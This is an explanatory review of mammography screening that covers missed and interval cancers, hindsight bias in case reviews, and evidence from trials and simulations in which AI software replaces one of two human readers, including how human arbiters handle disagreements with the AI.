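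Reviews elsewhere have used similar categories. For *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes*, teams of radiologists in Spain classified 1,012 interval cancers. For *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists reviewed 429 interval cancers in southern Sweden, and an AI system also analysed the mammograms. The newest review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), covers 46 interval cancers from Bergen, where the women had tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin slices so that overlapping tissue hides less.

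| Review | Cancers | Clearly visible ("missed") | Minimal signs | Nothing visible ("true" or "occult") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, interval cancers (*True and missed interval cancer*) | 1,010 | 24% | 28% | 47% |
| Spain, interval cancers (*Impact of Risk Factors*) | 1,012 | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| Southern Sweden, interval cancers (Lång and colleagues) | 429 | 13% | 26% | 61% |
| Bergen, interval cancers after tomosynthesis (Moshina and colleagues) | 46 | 17% | 41% | 41% |
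| Norway, next-round cancers (Hovda, Tsuruda and colleagues) | 1,225 | 22% | 32% | 46% |

In all four reviews of interval cancers, between about an eighth and a quarter of the cancers were clearly visible at the screening, and between two-fifths and three-fifths showed nothing. Many of those that showed nothing probably grew quickly afterwards. In the large Norwegian review, 41% of the "true" interval cancers were found in the last six months before the next screening was due, compared with 17% of the occult ones, which were already invisible for other reasons.

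The middle column is the least comparable because reviewers define it differently. Moshina and colleagues split their minimal signs almost evenly between subtle findings at the cancer site and findings too non-specific to justify a recall. A strict reader might have recalled some women in the first group but hardly any in the second.

These reviews include women whom a reader had flagged, so they don't show exactly what both readers missed. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer missed at screening; hindsight or mistakes?*, looked up the original scores for nearly all the cancers in the two Norwegian reviews. At least one reader had flagged the mammogram in 21% of the missed interval cancers and 8% of the others, so both readers had passed 79% of the missed ones. If this analysis defined "missed" as the 2021 review did, about 22% of the interval cancers that both readers had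 passed were clearly visible in hindsight, compared with 24% of all interval cancers.

### What hindsight does to the count

Reviewers who know where a cancer appeared will look at that spot, and a faint shadow that would seem insignificant in a routine reading can then look obvious. *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) measured this hindsight bias by having six Norwegian radiologists review the same 231 interval cancers in several ways.

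When the radiologists didn't know which women had cancer, 19.9% of the interval cancers counted as missed if they worked alone and 23.4% if they worked in pairs. When they had the later images, the share was 35.9% if they worked alone and 33.8% if they had to reach a consensus. Knowing which women had cancer thus added between 10 and 16 percentage points, depending on which designs are compared.

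The share of cancers counted as missed depended even more on how a miss was defined. It was 16.8% if at least four radiologists had to give a score of 2 or higher, and 1.3% (three of 231) if the required score was 4 ("probably malignant") or higher.

Even the blinded readings were unlike real screening. The radiologists read the interval cancers mixed in with 117 screen-detected cancers and 373 normal cases, so almost half of the women had cancer. In a screening programme, fewer than one in 100 do, and readers who expect to find cancer presumably flag more cases.

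Some later researchers have tried to limit the bias. The Swedish reviewers looked at the screening mammogram before they saw the one from the diagnosis, which may partly explain why their share of clearly visible cancers is the lowest in the table. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women*, a Dutch study, also withheld the later mammogram at first. The 2021 Norwegian review did not, and it acknowledges that its design yields the highest share of missed cancers. The reviewers used this design partly because the sessions were meant to teach the participating radiologists.

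There may also be a bias in the other direction, because reviewers often come from the centres they are judging and may be reluctant to call a colleague's reading a mistake. None of these studies measured this bias, so the Norwegian 24% is best treated as a high estimate, not a strict upper limit.

### Does it matter that a cancer was visible?

Overlooking a visible cancer can worsen a woman's outlook because it delays treatment by months. A cancer that was invisible at screening but caused symptoms soon afterwards has probably grown fast, which is also a bad sign. Among 788 Norwegian women with invasive interval cancers, Tsuruda and colleagues found that 47% of the cancers that had not been visible at screening were of the highest grade, compared with 36% of the clearly visible ones.

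Women whose cancer had been clearly visible had a 31% higher risk of death from any cause, after adjusting for age and tumour type, size and grade. The margin of error runs from 23% lower to 123% higher, so the study can't show whether the delay caused deaths. Only 39 of the 788 women had died of breast cancer by the end of follow-up.

*The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* summarises a more worrying result from a Welsh review of 692 interval cancers from 1998 to 2001, in which 55% of women with missed cancers were alive after ten years, compared with 77.5% of those with true interval cancers. Treatment has improved a good deal since then, and Tsuruda and colleagues note that three of the four earlier studies of this question found no difference in overall survival.

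In Sweden, 35 of the 429 women died of their interval cancer or had cancer that had spread to distant parts of the body. The earlier mammogram showed nothing in 20 of these 35 women, so a better reader would not have found their cancers. It showed minimal signs in eight and a clearly visible cancer in seven.

### How many mammograms would someone have to read again?

Martiniussen and colleagues did not calculate how much extra reading it would take to find these cancers, but their counts allow a rough answer. Both readers passed about 437,100 mammograms, and 735 of those women had an interval cancer:

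437,100 ÷ 735 ≈ 595

Someone would have to reread about 595 concordant negatives to find one woman who later had an interval cancer. For most of these women, rereading would not help, because the cancer did not show clearly or did not show at all. If 24% of the 735 interval cancers were clearly visible, as in the 2021 Norwegian review, rereading could find about 180, or one in roughly 2,400 mammograms. At the Norwegian average of 41 seconds per reading, that is about 27 hours of reading per cancer found. With the Swedish share of 13%, rereading could find one in about 4,500 mammograms.

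The calculation assumes that the proportions found in a review of all interval cancers also hold for those where both readers had judged the mammogram normal. It also assumes that the person rereading the mammograms never overlooks a clearly visible cancer, which is optimistic because two trained readers have already overlooked such cancers.

Rereading would also find some next-round cancers earlier. If 22% of the 1,650 in the concordant negative group were clearly visible, that would add about 360 cancers and reduce the rereading to roughly 800 mammograms for each visible cancer of either kind. Finding these cancers earlier probably brings less benefit on average. Among invasive next-round cancers, Hovda, Tsuruda and colleagues found that 14% of the missed ones were of the highest grade, compared with 30% of those that had not been visible. A cancer that was visible two years earlier and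 is still a modest size when screening finds it has probably been growing slowly.

The extra reader would also raise false alarms. If they flagged 1% of the mammograms that both readers had passed, about 4,400 women would need arbitration or further tests, to find at most 540 visible cancers. Among women attending for the first time, second readers in England flagged more than 2% of the mammograms that the first reader had passed.

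### How many would two readers miss by chance?

Two readers can miss the same cancer by chance. One way to check whether chance is enough to explain these shared misses is to calculate how many cancers both readers would miss if their errors were independent, meaning that a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. This calculation again uses the Norwegian counts, and Martiniussen and colleagues did not publish its result.

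Both readers flagged 2,327 of the screen-detected cancers, and only one reader flagged the other 697. If the two readers were equally good, each was the only one to flag about 349. Reader A then found 2,676 cancers in all, and reader B also found 2,327 of these, or 87%. If the errors were independent, reader B would have found 87% of the cancers that reader A missed as well. Reader B's 349 extra cancers would then be 87% of about 401, leaving 52 that neither reader found. In one line:

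missed by both = (only A flagged × only B flagged) ÷ both flagged = (348.5 × 348.5) ÷ 2,327 ≈ 52

An unequal split of the 697 would give a smaller number. For example, if one reader alone had flagged 500 and the other alone had flagged 197, the result would be about 42.

The calculation also leaves out cancers that a reader flagged but arbitration or the clinic dismissed. Adding every dismissed woman who was diagnosed with cancer before or at the next screening raises the estimate to about 113. This estimate is high because some of those cancers had probably not developed at the time of the first mammogram.

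The reviews suggest a much larger number, about 540, made up of about 180 interval cancers and 360 next-round cancers that were clearly visible on mammograms both readers had passed. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* made the same kind of estimate for a trial in Bergen by applying the 24% and 22% to the group who had standard mammograms, and cautioned that the result might be too high. Hindsight bias certainly inflates the 540. But for chance alone to account for them, nine out of ten would have to seem clearly visible only because of hindsight, or about four out of five with the more generous estimate. The blinded readings in the 2005 study don't suggest an error of that size, except under its strictest definition of a miss.

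The more likely explanation is that some cancers are harder for every reader to find. Suppose there are 1,000 cancers, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. Each reader finds 98% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, and the readers never influence each other. On average, both readers flag 800 of the cancers, and each flags another 64 that the other misses. From these counts, the formula above would predict that both readers miss five cancers. They actually miss 72, almost all of them hard. Their errors coincide because both struggle with the same images, not because either is careless.

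The figures in this example are invented, and none of the studies here measured how strongly two readers' errors are correlated in screening. The 2005 study comes closest. At least four of the radiologists gave a score of 2 or higher to only 39 of its 231 interval cancers, so adding another radiologist would often not have helped.

### Why two readers overlook the same cancer

Dense breast tissue is the best-known reason that both readers miss a cancer. It appears white on a mammogram, as tumours do, so it can hide them. In the large Norwegian review, 51% of women with interval cancer had dense breasts, compared with 34% of women with screen-detected cancer. In Sweden, 80% of women with interval cancer had dense breasts, though that programme also screens women in their forties, who tend to have denser breasts.

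Breast density seems to be a better explanation for cancers that do not show on a mammogram than for visible ones that readers overlook. In the Norwegian review, dense breasts were about equally common whether the interval cancer had been clearly visible at screening, had shown minimal signs or had developed later. They were more common only among women with occult cancers (88 of 126). Hovda, Tsuruda and colleagues found no difference in density between the categories of cancer found at the next screening round.

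Subtle signs are a more likely reason for shared misses. Of the interval cancers with minimal signs, 65% had appeared at screening as an asymmetry, an area where one breast looks different from the other. Half of these were visible in only one of the two views. Healthy women often have such asymmetries, usually because normal tissue overlaps in the image. If both readers follow the sensible rule of passing them, both will miss the few that are cancer.

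The type of cancer also matters. In the study by Martiniussen and colleagues, invasive lobular carcinoma made up 13.5% of the interval cancers that both readers had passed, compared with 7.9% of the screen-detected cancers. This type often spreads through the breast without forming a distinct lump.

About a third of the clearly visible cancers that both readers missed had appeared as a mass at screening. Of those masses, 90% had blurred or spiky edges, which usually lead to a recall if a reader notices them. The 2021 review therefore suggests that the readers often failed to notice the mass or were not alert enough. Another third had appeared as asymmetries, half of which were new or had grown since the previous mammogram.

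Hovda, Tsuruda and colleagues distinguish between failing to notice an abnormality and noticing it but judging it harmless. A second reader is probably a better safeguard against the first kind of error, because two readers' attention rarely lapses on the same images. Misjudgements are more likely to coincide because the readers have similar training and see the same earlier images. According to the 2021 review, readers sometimes decide against recall for a suspicious finding because it has barely changed over several screenings. Both readers can dismiss a slow-growing cancer for this reason.

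Both readers will miss a tumour that lies outside the image, which can happen if the radiographer positions the breast badly. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance*, an American study, classifies technical errors separately from reading errors. The Norwegian reviewers had no separate category for technical errors, and the 2021 review acknowledges that some of the cancers it classed as occult may have been outside the image.

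## What happens when AI replaces one reader?

AI can replace one of the two readers without changing the rest of the pathway. The software scores each mammogram for how suspicious it looks and flags those that score above a chosen threshold, called the operating point. When AI and the human reader disagree, the case goes to human arbitration, as it would with two human readers. A person therefore still looks at every mammogram, and AI cannot recall anyone by itself.

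Small changes in the AI's operating point can have large effects on cancer detection and recall. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies, includes a Danish simulation that tried two operating points for the same software on the same mammograms. At 9.57, one reader and AI would have found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 3.4% of the women. At 9.71, they would have found 5.1 per 1,000 and recalled 2.7%. Two human readers had found 5.7 per 1,000 and recalled 2.7%.

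### The Stockholm trial

ScreenTrustCAD was the first prospective test of an AI second reader, one in which the software's flags affected which women had further tests. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which included 55,581 women aged 40 to 74 who came for routine screening at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and the AI each read every mammogram without knowing the others' decisions. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman.

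Before the trial, the researchers set the AI's operating point using 6,625 older examinations from two Stockholm hospitals. They chose the score at which one radiologist and AI would have found 2% more cancers than two radiologists, and did not change it during the trial.

The hospital recorded all three decisions for every woman, so the researchers could work out from one dataset what different combinations of readers would have found. For example, to estimate the results for one radiologist plus AI, they left out the cases that only the second radiologist had flagged.

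| Readers before arbitration | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Compared with two radiologists (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 (7.4%) | 1,629 (2.9%) | 250 | – |
| First radiologist and AI | 4,972 (8.9%) | 1,556 (2.8%) | 261 | 4% more cancers (0% to 9% more) |
| AI alone | 3,162 (5.7%) | 861 (1.5%) | 246 | 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more) |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 (10.8%) | 1,716 (3.1%) | 269 | 8% more (4% to 11% more) |

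The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. For all three combinations with AI, the margin was a 15% relative loss of cancers, or about 37 of the 250. Dembrower and colleagues based this on an earlier study, in which the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. The margin is generous, because losing one cancer in seven would be harmful. But the result does not depend on it, because the lower end of each confidence interval is well inside the margin.

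The 11 extra cancers found by one radiologist and AI are a net gain. AI flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, and it marked the right place in every case, but eight cancers that only the second radiologist had flagged would have been missed. The number of invasive cancers detected rose from 195 to 200, and the number that were larger than 2 cm or had spread to lymph nodes rose from 77 to 81.

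One radiologist and AI together flagged 21% more mammograms than two radiologists, but recalls fell slightly because the arbiters dismissed more of the flagged cases. AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with 47% fewer recalls. This result doesn't show what would happen if AI were the only reader, because the arbiters knew when two radiologists had cleared a mammogram that AI had flagged. Without that knowledge, they might have recalled more women.

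Lunit, the South Korean company that makes the software, part-funded the trial by reimbursing the hospital's costs, and one of the researchers had received speaker fees from the company. According to the paper, the funders had no role in the design or analysis. The researchers chose Lunit's system because it performed best of three commercial products in a 2020 comparison by some of the same researchers.

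### What the trial could not measure

Because the paired design has all readers judge the same women, differences between groups of women cannot explain the result. But each woman has only one outcome, which follows from all three readings together. When AI flagged a cancer that neither radiologist had flagged, the hospital found and treated it, so nobody can know whether it would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, been found at the next screening, or never troubled the woman. The trial therefore cannot show whether an AI second reader reduces interval cancers or increases overdiagnosis.

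Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up, which should let them estimate sensitivity and see whether any reader had flagged the interval cancers before the arbiters dismissed them. But it can't provide a separate interval cancer rate for each combination of readers. To compare those rates, researchers need to assign women to different ways of reading. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports such a comparison from MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of AI triage. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, a difference that may be due to chance.

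The arbiters in Stockholm could also see the AI's score and markings for every case, including those that only a radiologist had flagged. Even the row for two radiologists therefore does not quite represent ordinary practice. As in the earlier studies of double reading, the radiologists knew a colleague would read the same mammogram. The trial took place at one hospital, with one make of mammography machine and radiologists who had a median of 17 years' experience.

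### Routine use in Stockholm

Sankt Göran replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram with AI in June 2023. According to Nicholls, in *One AI, one radiologist*, a shortage of breast radiologists had left staff working evenings and weekends to clear the backlog. *Humans think outside the pixels*, which explored the radiologists' views during the trial, found that they were generally positive about AI but preferred it as a complement to human readers rather than as the independent reader it became.

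In December 2024, Dembrower presented results from July 2023 to March 2024 and compared them with the same nine months in 2018–19, before the pandemic. According to Lunit's announcement, carried by Imaging Technology News (2024), the recall rate fell from 2.8% to 2.5% and the cancer detection rate rose 15%, from 4.8 to 5.5 per 1,000.

The rise in detection is doubtful. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* gives the same rates, but its counts are 93 cancers in 16,217 examinations before the change and 154 in 26,629 afterwards. That is 5.7 and 5.8 per 1,000, almost no rise, so either the counts or the rates must be wrong. Even if the rates are right, chance could easily produce the difference between them, with only 247 cancers in total.

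Nicholls reports newer figures from a talk that Dembrower gave in September 2025, with a 26% fall in the recall rate and a 12.2% rise in cancer detection, but does not give the counts behind them. The fall in recalls is large, but equipment, readers and the women attending can all change over several years, so AI may not explain all of it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the literature from 2015 to 2025, advises caution about before-and-after comparisons like this one, which have tended to report larger gains than the one randomised trial that showed an increase.

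Data on interval cancers are again missing. AuntMinnie reports that Dembrower expected them by June 2025. At the meeting that September, the Viennese radiologist Pascal Baltzer still described interval cancer data as the next step for AI in screening generally.

### When past recalls decide who had cancer

Most other studies of an AI second reader are simulations. Researchers run the software on old mammograms and calculate what would have happened if its decision had replaced one reader's. They then need a reference standard, which is a list of the women who had cancer. The easiest list to obtain is of the women whose cancers the screening programme diagnosed at the time, but it favours the human readers.

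Suppose AI flags a small tumour that both readers missed. The programme never recalled the woman for tests, so the correct flag counts as a false alarm. If a human reader had flagged the same tumour, tests could have confirmed it. This standard counts only the cancers that one or both readers found, so AI can at best equal the two readers together.

Simulated arbitration can add to the disadvantage. When both original readers passed a mammogram, no arbiter looked at it, so some studies use the second reader's decision in place of arbitration. Because that reader passed the mammogram, every cancer that only AI flagged counts as missed. Sossavi and colleagues list three large simulations of this type, one from Australia, one from Denmark, and one from Britain and Hungary. In all three, one reader and AI found between 4% and 11% fewer cancers than two readers, but the design made it almost impossible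 for them to find more.

Sossavi and colleagues pooled the studies in which AI replaced a reader, including ScreenTrustCAD. Cancer detection was 2% lower than with two readers, with plausible values from 8% lower to 5% higher. Recalls were 12% higher, with plausible values from 10% lower to 39% higher. These results give some reassurance that AI does not miss many cancers that two readers would find. They are weak evidence on whether AI finds additional cancers, because several of the studies could not count them.

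Following the women for longer makes the comparison fairer, since some of the AI's apparent false alarms turn out to be cancers. But it can also overstate the AI's accuracy. If the AI flags a harmless shadow in a woman who happens to develop cancer elsewhere in the breast three years later, the flag may be counted as correct. The two newest large studies both have long follow-up, so both may overstate the AI's accuracy in this way.

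### A Dutch simulation with four years of follow-up

In *AI as an independent second reader*, Van Winkel, Peters and colleagues (2025) ran Transpara, a commercial system, on 42,236 mammograms taken in the Dutch programme between September 2016 and August 2018. They used the national cancer registry to identify every cancer over the next four years: 291 screen-detected cancers, 102 interval cancers and 187 found later.

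| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 1,244 (2.9%) | 2,112 (5.0%) |
| Screen-detected cancers among them | 291 | 282 |
| Interval cancers among them | not reported | 29 |
| Later cancers among them | not reported | 38 |

One radiologist and AI would have missed nine of the cancers that the programme found, but would have flagged 67 women whose cancers the programme found only later or not at all. The reported gain in sensitivity was 8.4%, with an uncertainty range of 5.7% to 11.2%. This is smaller than the gain calculated from the counts in the table, presumably because the two radiologists had also recalled a few women whose cancers were diagnosed later.

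Recalls also increased by 70%, but the two columns are not fully comparable. The figure for two radiologists comes from the real programme, in which radiologists discussed their disagreements. The simulation with AI had no arbitration and counted every flag as a recall. Arbiters would have dismissed many of the extra false alarms, but also some of the 67 cancers. Van Winkel and colleagues conclude that the method needs an effective arbitration process.

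Allegretto reports in *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* that 57 of the 61 later cancers flagged by AI (93%) were invasive by the time of diagnosis, compared with 67% of the screen-detected cancers. Hall (2025) mistakenly reports the difference between these shares, 26.7 percentage points, as the share that was invasive. Allegretto also quotes the researchers' view that finding these cancers earlier "does not increase overdiagnosis", since they were diagnosed anyway.

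That is reasonable for the 61 cancers, but the study could not have detected overdiagnosis by AI. If the software flagged a harmless cancer that never caused symptoms and no later screening found, the study counted the flag as a false alarm. In a real programme, the clinic might have found and treated that cancer.

### 231 cancers gained and 40 lost

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of software developed by Google, whose researchers co-wrote the paper. The test used the mammograms of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services, most of them taken in 2015 and 2016. The study counted a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed within 39 months. Of the 2,001 women who met that definition, 876 had screen-detected cancers, 336 had interval cancers and 789 had next-round cancers.

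The main comparison was between AI and the first human reader, before any arbitration. The figures for repeat screenings are calculated from the published rates.

| | AI | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women with cancer flagged, per 1,000 screened | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| All women flagged | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Flagged at first screening | 7.1% | 11.8% |
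| Flagged at repeat screenings | about 6.4% | about 4.5% |

As in the study by Warren and colleagues, the 39 months of follow-up make the sensitivities look low. When Kelly and colleagues counted only screen-detected cancers, the same software had a sensitivity of 91.3%. The stricter standard lowers the AI's measured sensitivity but also credits it with the later cancers it flagged. It flagged about a quarter of the interval cancers and a quarter of the next-round cancers.

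Some of that credit is questionable. Among women AI flagged who later had an interval cancer, it marked the correct breast in 88% of cases but the exact spot in only 58%. For cancers found at the next screening round, the figures were 86% and 53%. A clinic that examines the wrong spot may well find nothing and send the woman home.

Kelly and colleagues set a non-inferiority margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity, which is very lenient for specificity. The first readers flagged about 5,500 women without cancer, and a five-point drop in specificity would have more than doubled that number and still counted as non-inferior. The actual drop was 0.9 points, which meant about 1,000 more false alarms, while 208 more women with cancer were correctly flagged.

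The study then simulated replacing one of the two human readers with AI. One human and AI flagged 10.2 women with cancer per 1,000, compared with about 8.6 for two humans. This pairing required fewer readings before arbitration but considerably more arbitration. It flagged 231 cancers that two humans missed, and missed 40 that two humans flagged. High-risk cancers, which the study defined as invasive cancer or high-grade DCIS, made up 215 of the 231 gained and 35 of the 40 missed.

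The 231 are only potential gains. Both readers had judged those mammograms normal, so each woman would have benefited only if an arbiter had agreed with AI and a clinic had then found the cancer. Many of the 40, however, were presumably cancers that the programme had diagnosed at that screening, and replacing a reader would have delayed those diagnoses. If all 40 had been diagnosed then, about one in six of the 231 would have to be diagnosed to make up for them. A higher proportion seems likely, but this simulation stopped before arbitration. Warren and colleagues examined this question with real arbiters in a companion study.

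### Why a human and AI miss different cancers

Two human readers tend to struggle with the same images. AI may misread different ones, so it can be useful as one of the two readers even if it is no better overall than the human it replaces.

The earlier invented example of 800 easy and 200 hard cancers shows how. Each human reader finds 98% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, or 864 in all, and two together find 928. Suppose AI also finds 864, but by finding 93% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. One human and AI would together find about 951. This pair would find 23 more cancers than two humans, although AI is no more sensitive than the person it replaced, because the remaining human would catch most of the easy cancers AI misses.

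The Stockholm trial offers some evidence that AI and radiologists judge images differently. Both radiologists had passed 1,898 (60%) of the 3,162 mammograms that AI flagged. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that AI and humans flag somewhat different features as suspicious. In the Dutch study, AI recognised only 221 of the 291 screen-detected cancers, yet one radiologist and AI together flagged more cancers than two radiologists had found.

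The difference may arise partly because a person's attention can lapse at the end of a long session, while software applies the same calculation to every image. Another possible reason is that human readers can compare a mammogram with earlier ones and take symptoms into account, whereas Google's system in the NHS study used only the four current images. It may therefore flag a shadow that a radiologist would recognise as unchanged for years. However, human readers are sometimes falsely reassured by a lack of change, an error the system cannot make.

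However, if the same software reads every mammogram, it repeats its errors throughout the programme. Human readers differ in their blind spots, so a cancer that one would miss may go to another. Kelly and colleagues warn that the software's blind spots could go unnoticed and cause harm on a large scale.

Which reader the AI replaces may also matter. RSNA's *AI as a second reader in mammography* describes another retrospective study, in which replacing the first reader left cancer detection unchanged but replacing the second reduced sensitivity by 1.5%. This fits the English finding that second readers flagged a larger share of the screen-detected cancers than first readers. A programme whose more experienced readers tend to read second might do better to replace the first reader with AI.

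### First screenings and other subgroups

In the NHS study, AI had its clearest advantage among the 16,104 women attending for the first time. It flagged 39% fewer of them than the first human reader did. It also flagged more women with cancer (10.0 per 1,000, compared with 9.2), though this difference may be due to chance. AI flagged 7.1% of the women, fewer than the 8.5% the programme recalled after arbitration.

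At repeat screenings, AI flagged more cancers than the human readers but also more healthy women. Human readers flagged far fewer women once they had an earlier mammogram for comparison, whereas the share that AI flagged hardly changed. Most screened women have attended before, so if a programme introduced AI for everyone, its results would mostly resemble the less favourable ones from repeat screenings.

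Kelly and colleagues also compared AI with the first reader by age, ethnicity, breast density and area deprivation, and found no notable differences. In two groups, however, AI failed the test of non-inferiority for sensitivity. In the most deprived tenth of areas, its sensitivity was seven percentage points higher than the first reader's, but the margin of error ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. Among women of mixed ethnicity, its sensitivity was about five points lower, but only 21 of these women had cancer, so a single case changes the figure by almost five points.

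These results do not establish whether there is a bias. The researchers estimate that a reliable test for bias needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. They excluded women without a follow-up screening, unless those women had a cancer diagnosis or were near the upper age limit, and acknowledge that this may have left out some who find it hard to attend. In the Dutch study, the performance of one radiologist and AI did not vary significantly with breast density.

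### A trial run on new mammograms

Kelly and colleagues also ran the software at 12 sites in two London screening services between November 2023 and February 2024, to see whether it worked in a live service. The AI read new mammograms as they arrived, but its results did not affect any woman's care. Its result was available a median of 18 minutes after screening, compared with two days for the first human reading.

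The study included 9,266 of 10,878 cases. It excluded, among others, women with breast implants and examinations with missing or extra images. A service that replaced one reader with this software would still need a second human reader for the cases the software cannot process.

The researchers had chosen the operating points using mammograms from around 2016. These operating points turned out to be much too low, so after about two weeks the researchers raised them, aiming to keep the share of women flagged by AI no more than two percentage points above the first reader's.

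| | AI, first period | First reader, first period | AI, after the change | First reader, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% flagged | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% flagged | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The first service then met the target, but the second was still well above it. The software distinguished cancers from healthy tissue as well as before. Kelly and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy case. For individual breasts, it was 0.98 in both the old data and the live test. However, more of the healthy images now scored above the operating point.

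Newer machines were probably part of the reason. In the older data, AI had flagged 10.9% of women screened on a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% on an older one. Human readers had also become more selective since 2016, which widened the gap between them and AI. In Stockholm, Dembrower and colleagues likewise concluded that old data may not be enough to set an operating point and that hospitals may need to adjust it repeatedly. Karolinska Institutet (2023) advises using only software that has been properly tested on images from the same type of machine, and monitoring it continuously afterwards.

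An operating point that is too low is easier to detect than one that is too high, because it produces a surge of flags, which the London services could see within two weeks. One that is too high causes missed cancers, which come to light only over months or years. The whole live test included only 73 screen-detected cancers, too few to show whether AI was missing more than it should.

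## How do arbiters handle disagreements with AI?

When AI takes the place of one reader, arbiters have to judge many mammograms that two human readers would both have passed.

### Why simulations cannot answer the question

Old screening records contain no arbiter's decision for many of the mammograms on which AI and a radiologist disagree. In *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation* (2024), a study of 108,970 screenings in Western Australia, AI and the radiologist disagreed on 20,120 mammograms (18%) that had never gone to arbitration. Researchers who simulate an AI second reader must therefore assume what the arbiter would have decided.

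Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, tested software from the company Kheiron on 275,900 screenings from England and Hungary. When there was no arbiter's decision, they used the second reader's, so the simulated pathway dismissed every AI flag on a mammogram that both original readers had passed. AI flagged 111 women with interval cancers, but the simulated pathway recalled only 27 of them. AI also flagged 177 women whose cancers were found at the next screening round, and the pathway recalled 37 of them.

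For this reason, Sharma and colleagues regard their cancer detection figures as a lower bound. They also point out that an arbiter who did see a case might have decided differently if the second opinion had come from AI.

*AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2024) criticised this method because it makes the results with AI look too much like those of the original readers. Its own simulation, on 249,402 Danish mammograms, filled the gaps with a simulated arbiter as accurate as the real ones. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* gives the real arbiters' accuracy in the same screening population. Of the women whose cases they saw, the arbiters recalled 91.2% of those with cancer and dismissed 52.5% of those without.

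But those women went to arbitration because a radiologist had seen something suspicious. A cancer that two radiologists missed is probably harder to recognise, and an arbiter is unlikely to recall 91% of women with such cancers just because AI flagged them.

If AI flags 100 women with cancer whom both original readers passed, the method used by Sharma and colleagues recalls none of them, while an arbiter with the Danish accuracy recalls about 91. The difference comes entirely from the assumptions. Elhakim and colleagues acknowledge that the real-life effect is unknown, including any automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily.

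### Real arbiters in London

Warren and colleagues had practising readers arbitrate the cases. They used the records of 50,000 women aged 50 to 70, half from each of two London centres and most screened in 2016, to compare two versions of double reading. The human arm used the first and second readers' original decisions. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second reader's with one from Google's software. The researchers excluded 4,354 women whose mammograms the software could not process and 44 whose records were incomplete or contradictory, which left 45,602.

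Each centre's own rule determined which cases went to arbitration. Together the centres produced 8,732 arbitrations, about 60% of them in the AI arm.

The arbiters were 18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers from the two centres. They had 3 to 36 years of experience, but only one had used AI before. All watched a ten-minute video about the software and studied 100 practice cases that showed its decisions and the correct answers.

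The arbiters worked in pairs, on batches that could contain cases from both arms. Each pair first looked at the mammogram and at the one from the previous screening round, if there was one. They then saw the original readers' opinions or, in the AI arm, the first reader's opinion and the boxes the software had drawn around suspicious areas. They did not see the software's scores. Finally, they agreed on whether to recall the woman and marked the area that concerned them.

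| After arbitration | Two humans | One human and AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% | +1.2 points (−0.7 to +3.2) |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% | +0.3 points (0.0 to +0.6) |
| Recall rate | 4.2% | 3.9% | −0.3 points (−0.6 to 0.0) |
| Positive predictive value | 18.0% | 20.0% | +1.9 points (+1.0 to +2.9) |

Both sensitivities are near 50% because cancers found during the 39-month follow-up also counted. Of the 723 women counted as having cancer, 352 had screen-detected cancers, 136 had interval cancers and 235 had next-round cancers. The programme originally found only the 352 screen-detected cancers, so repeating its decisions exactly would have given a sensitivity of 49%.

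The AI arm met the study's non-inferiority test, which allowed a loss of up to five percentage points each in sensitivity and specificity. A five-point loss in sensitivity would have meant missing cancer in about 36 more women. That is a generous allowance, but the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity was a loss of only 0.7 points.

Almost all the improvement in specificity came from the centre that arbitrates only when the two readers disagree, where the recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7%. The rate hardly changed at the other centre, which arbitrates every flagged case. This is likely because the first centre recalls a woman without arbitration if both readers flag her. A human and AI probably agree on fewer false alarms than two humans do, so more false alarms reach an arbiter who can dismiss them.

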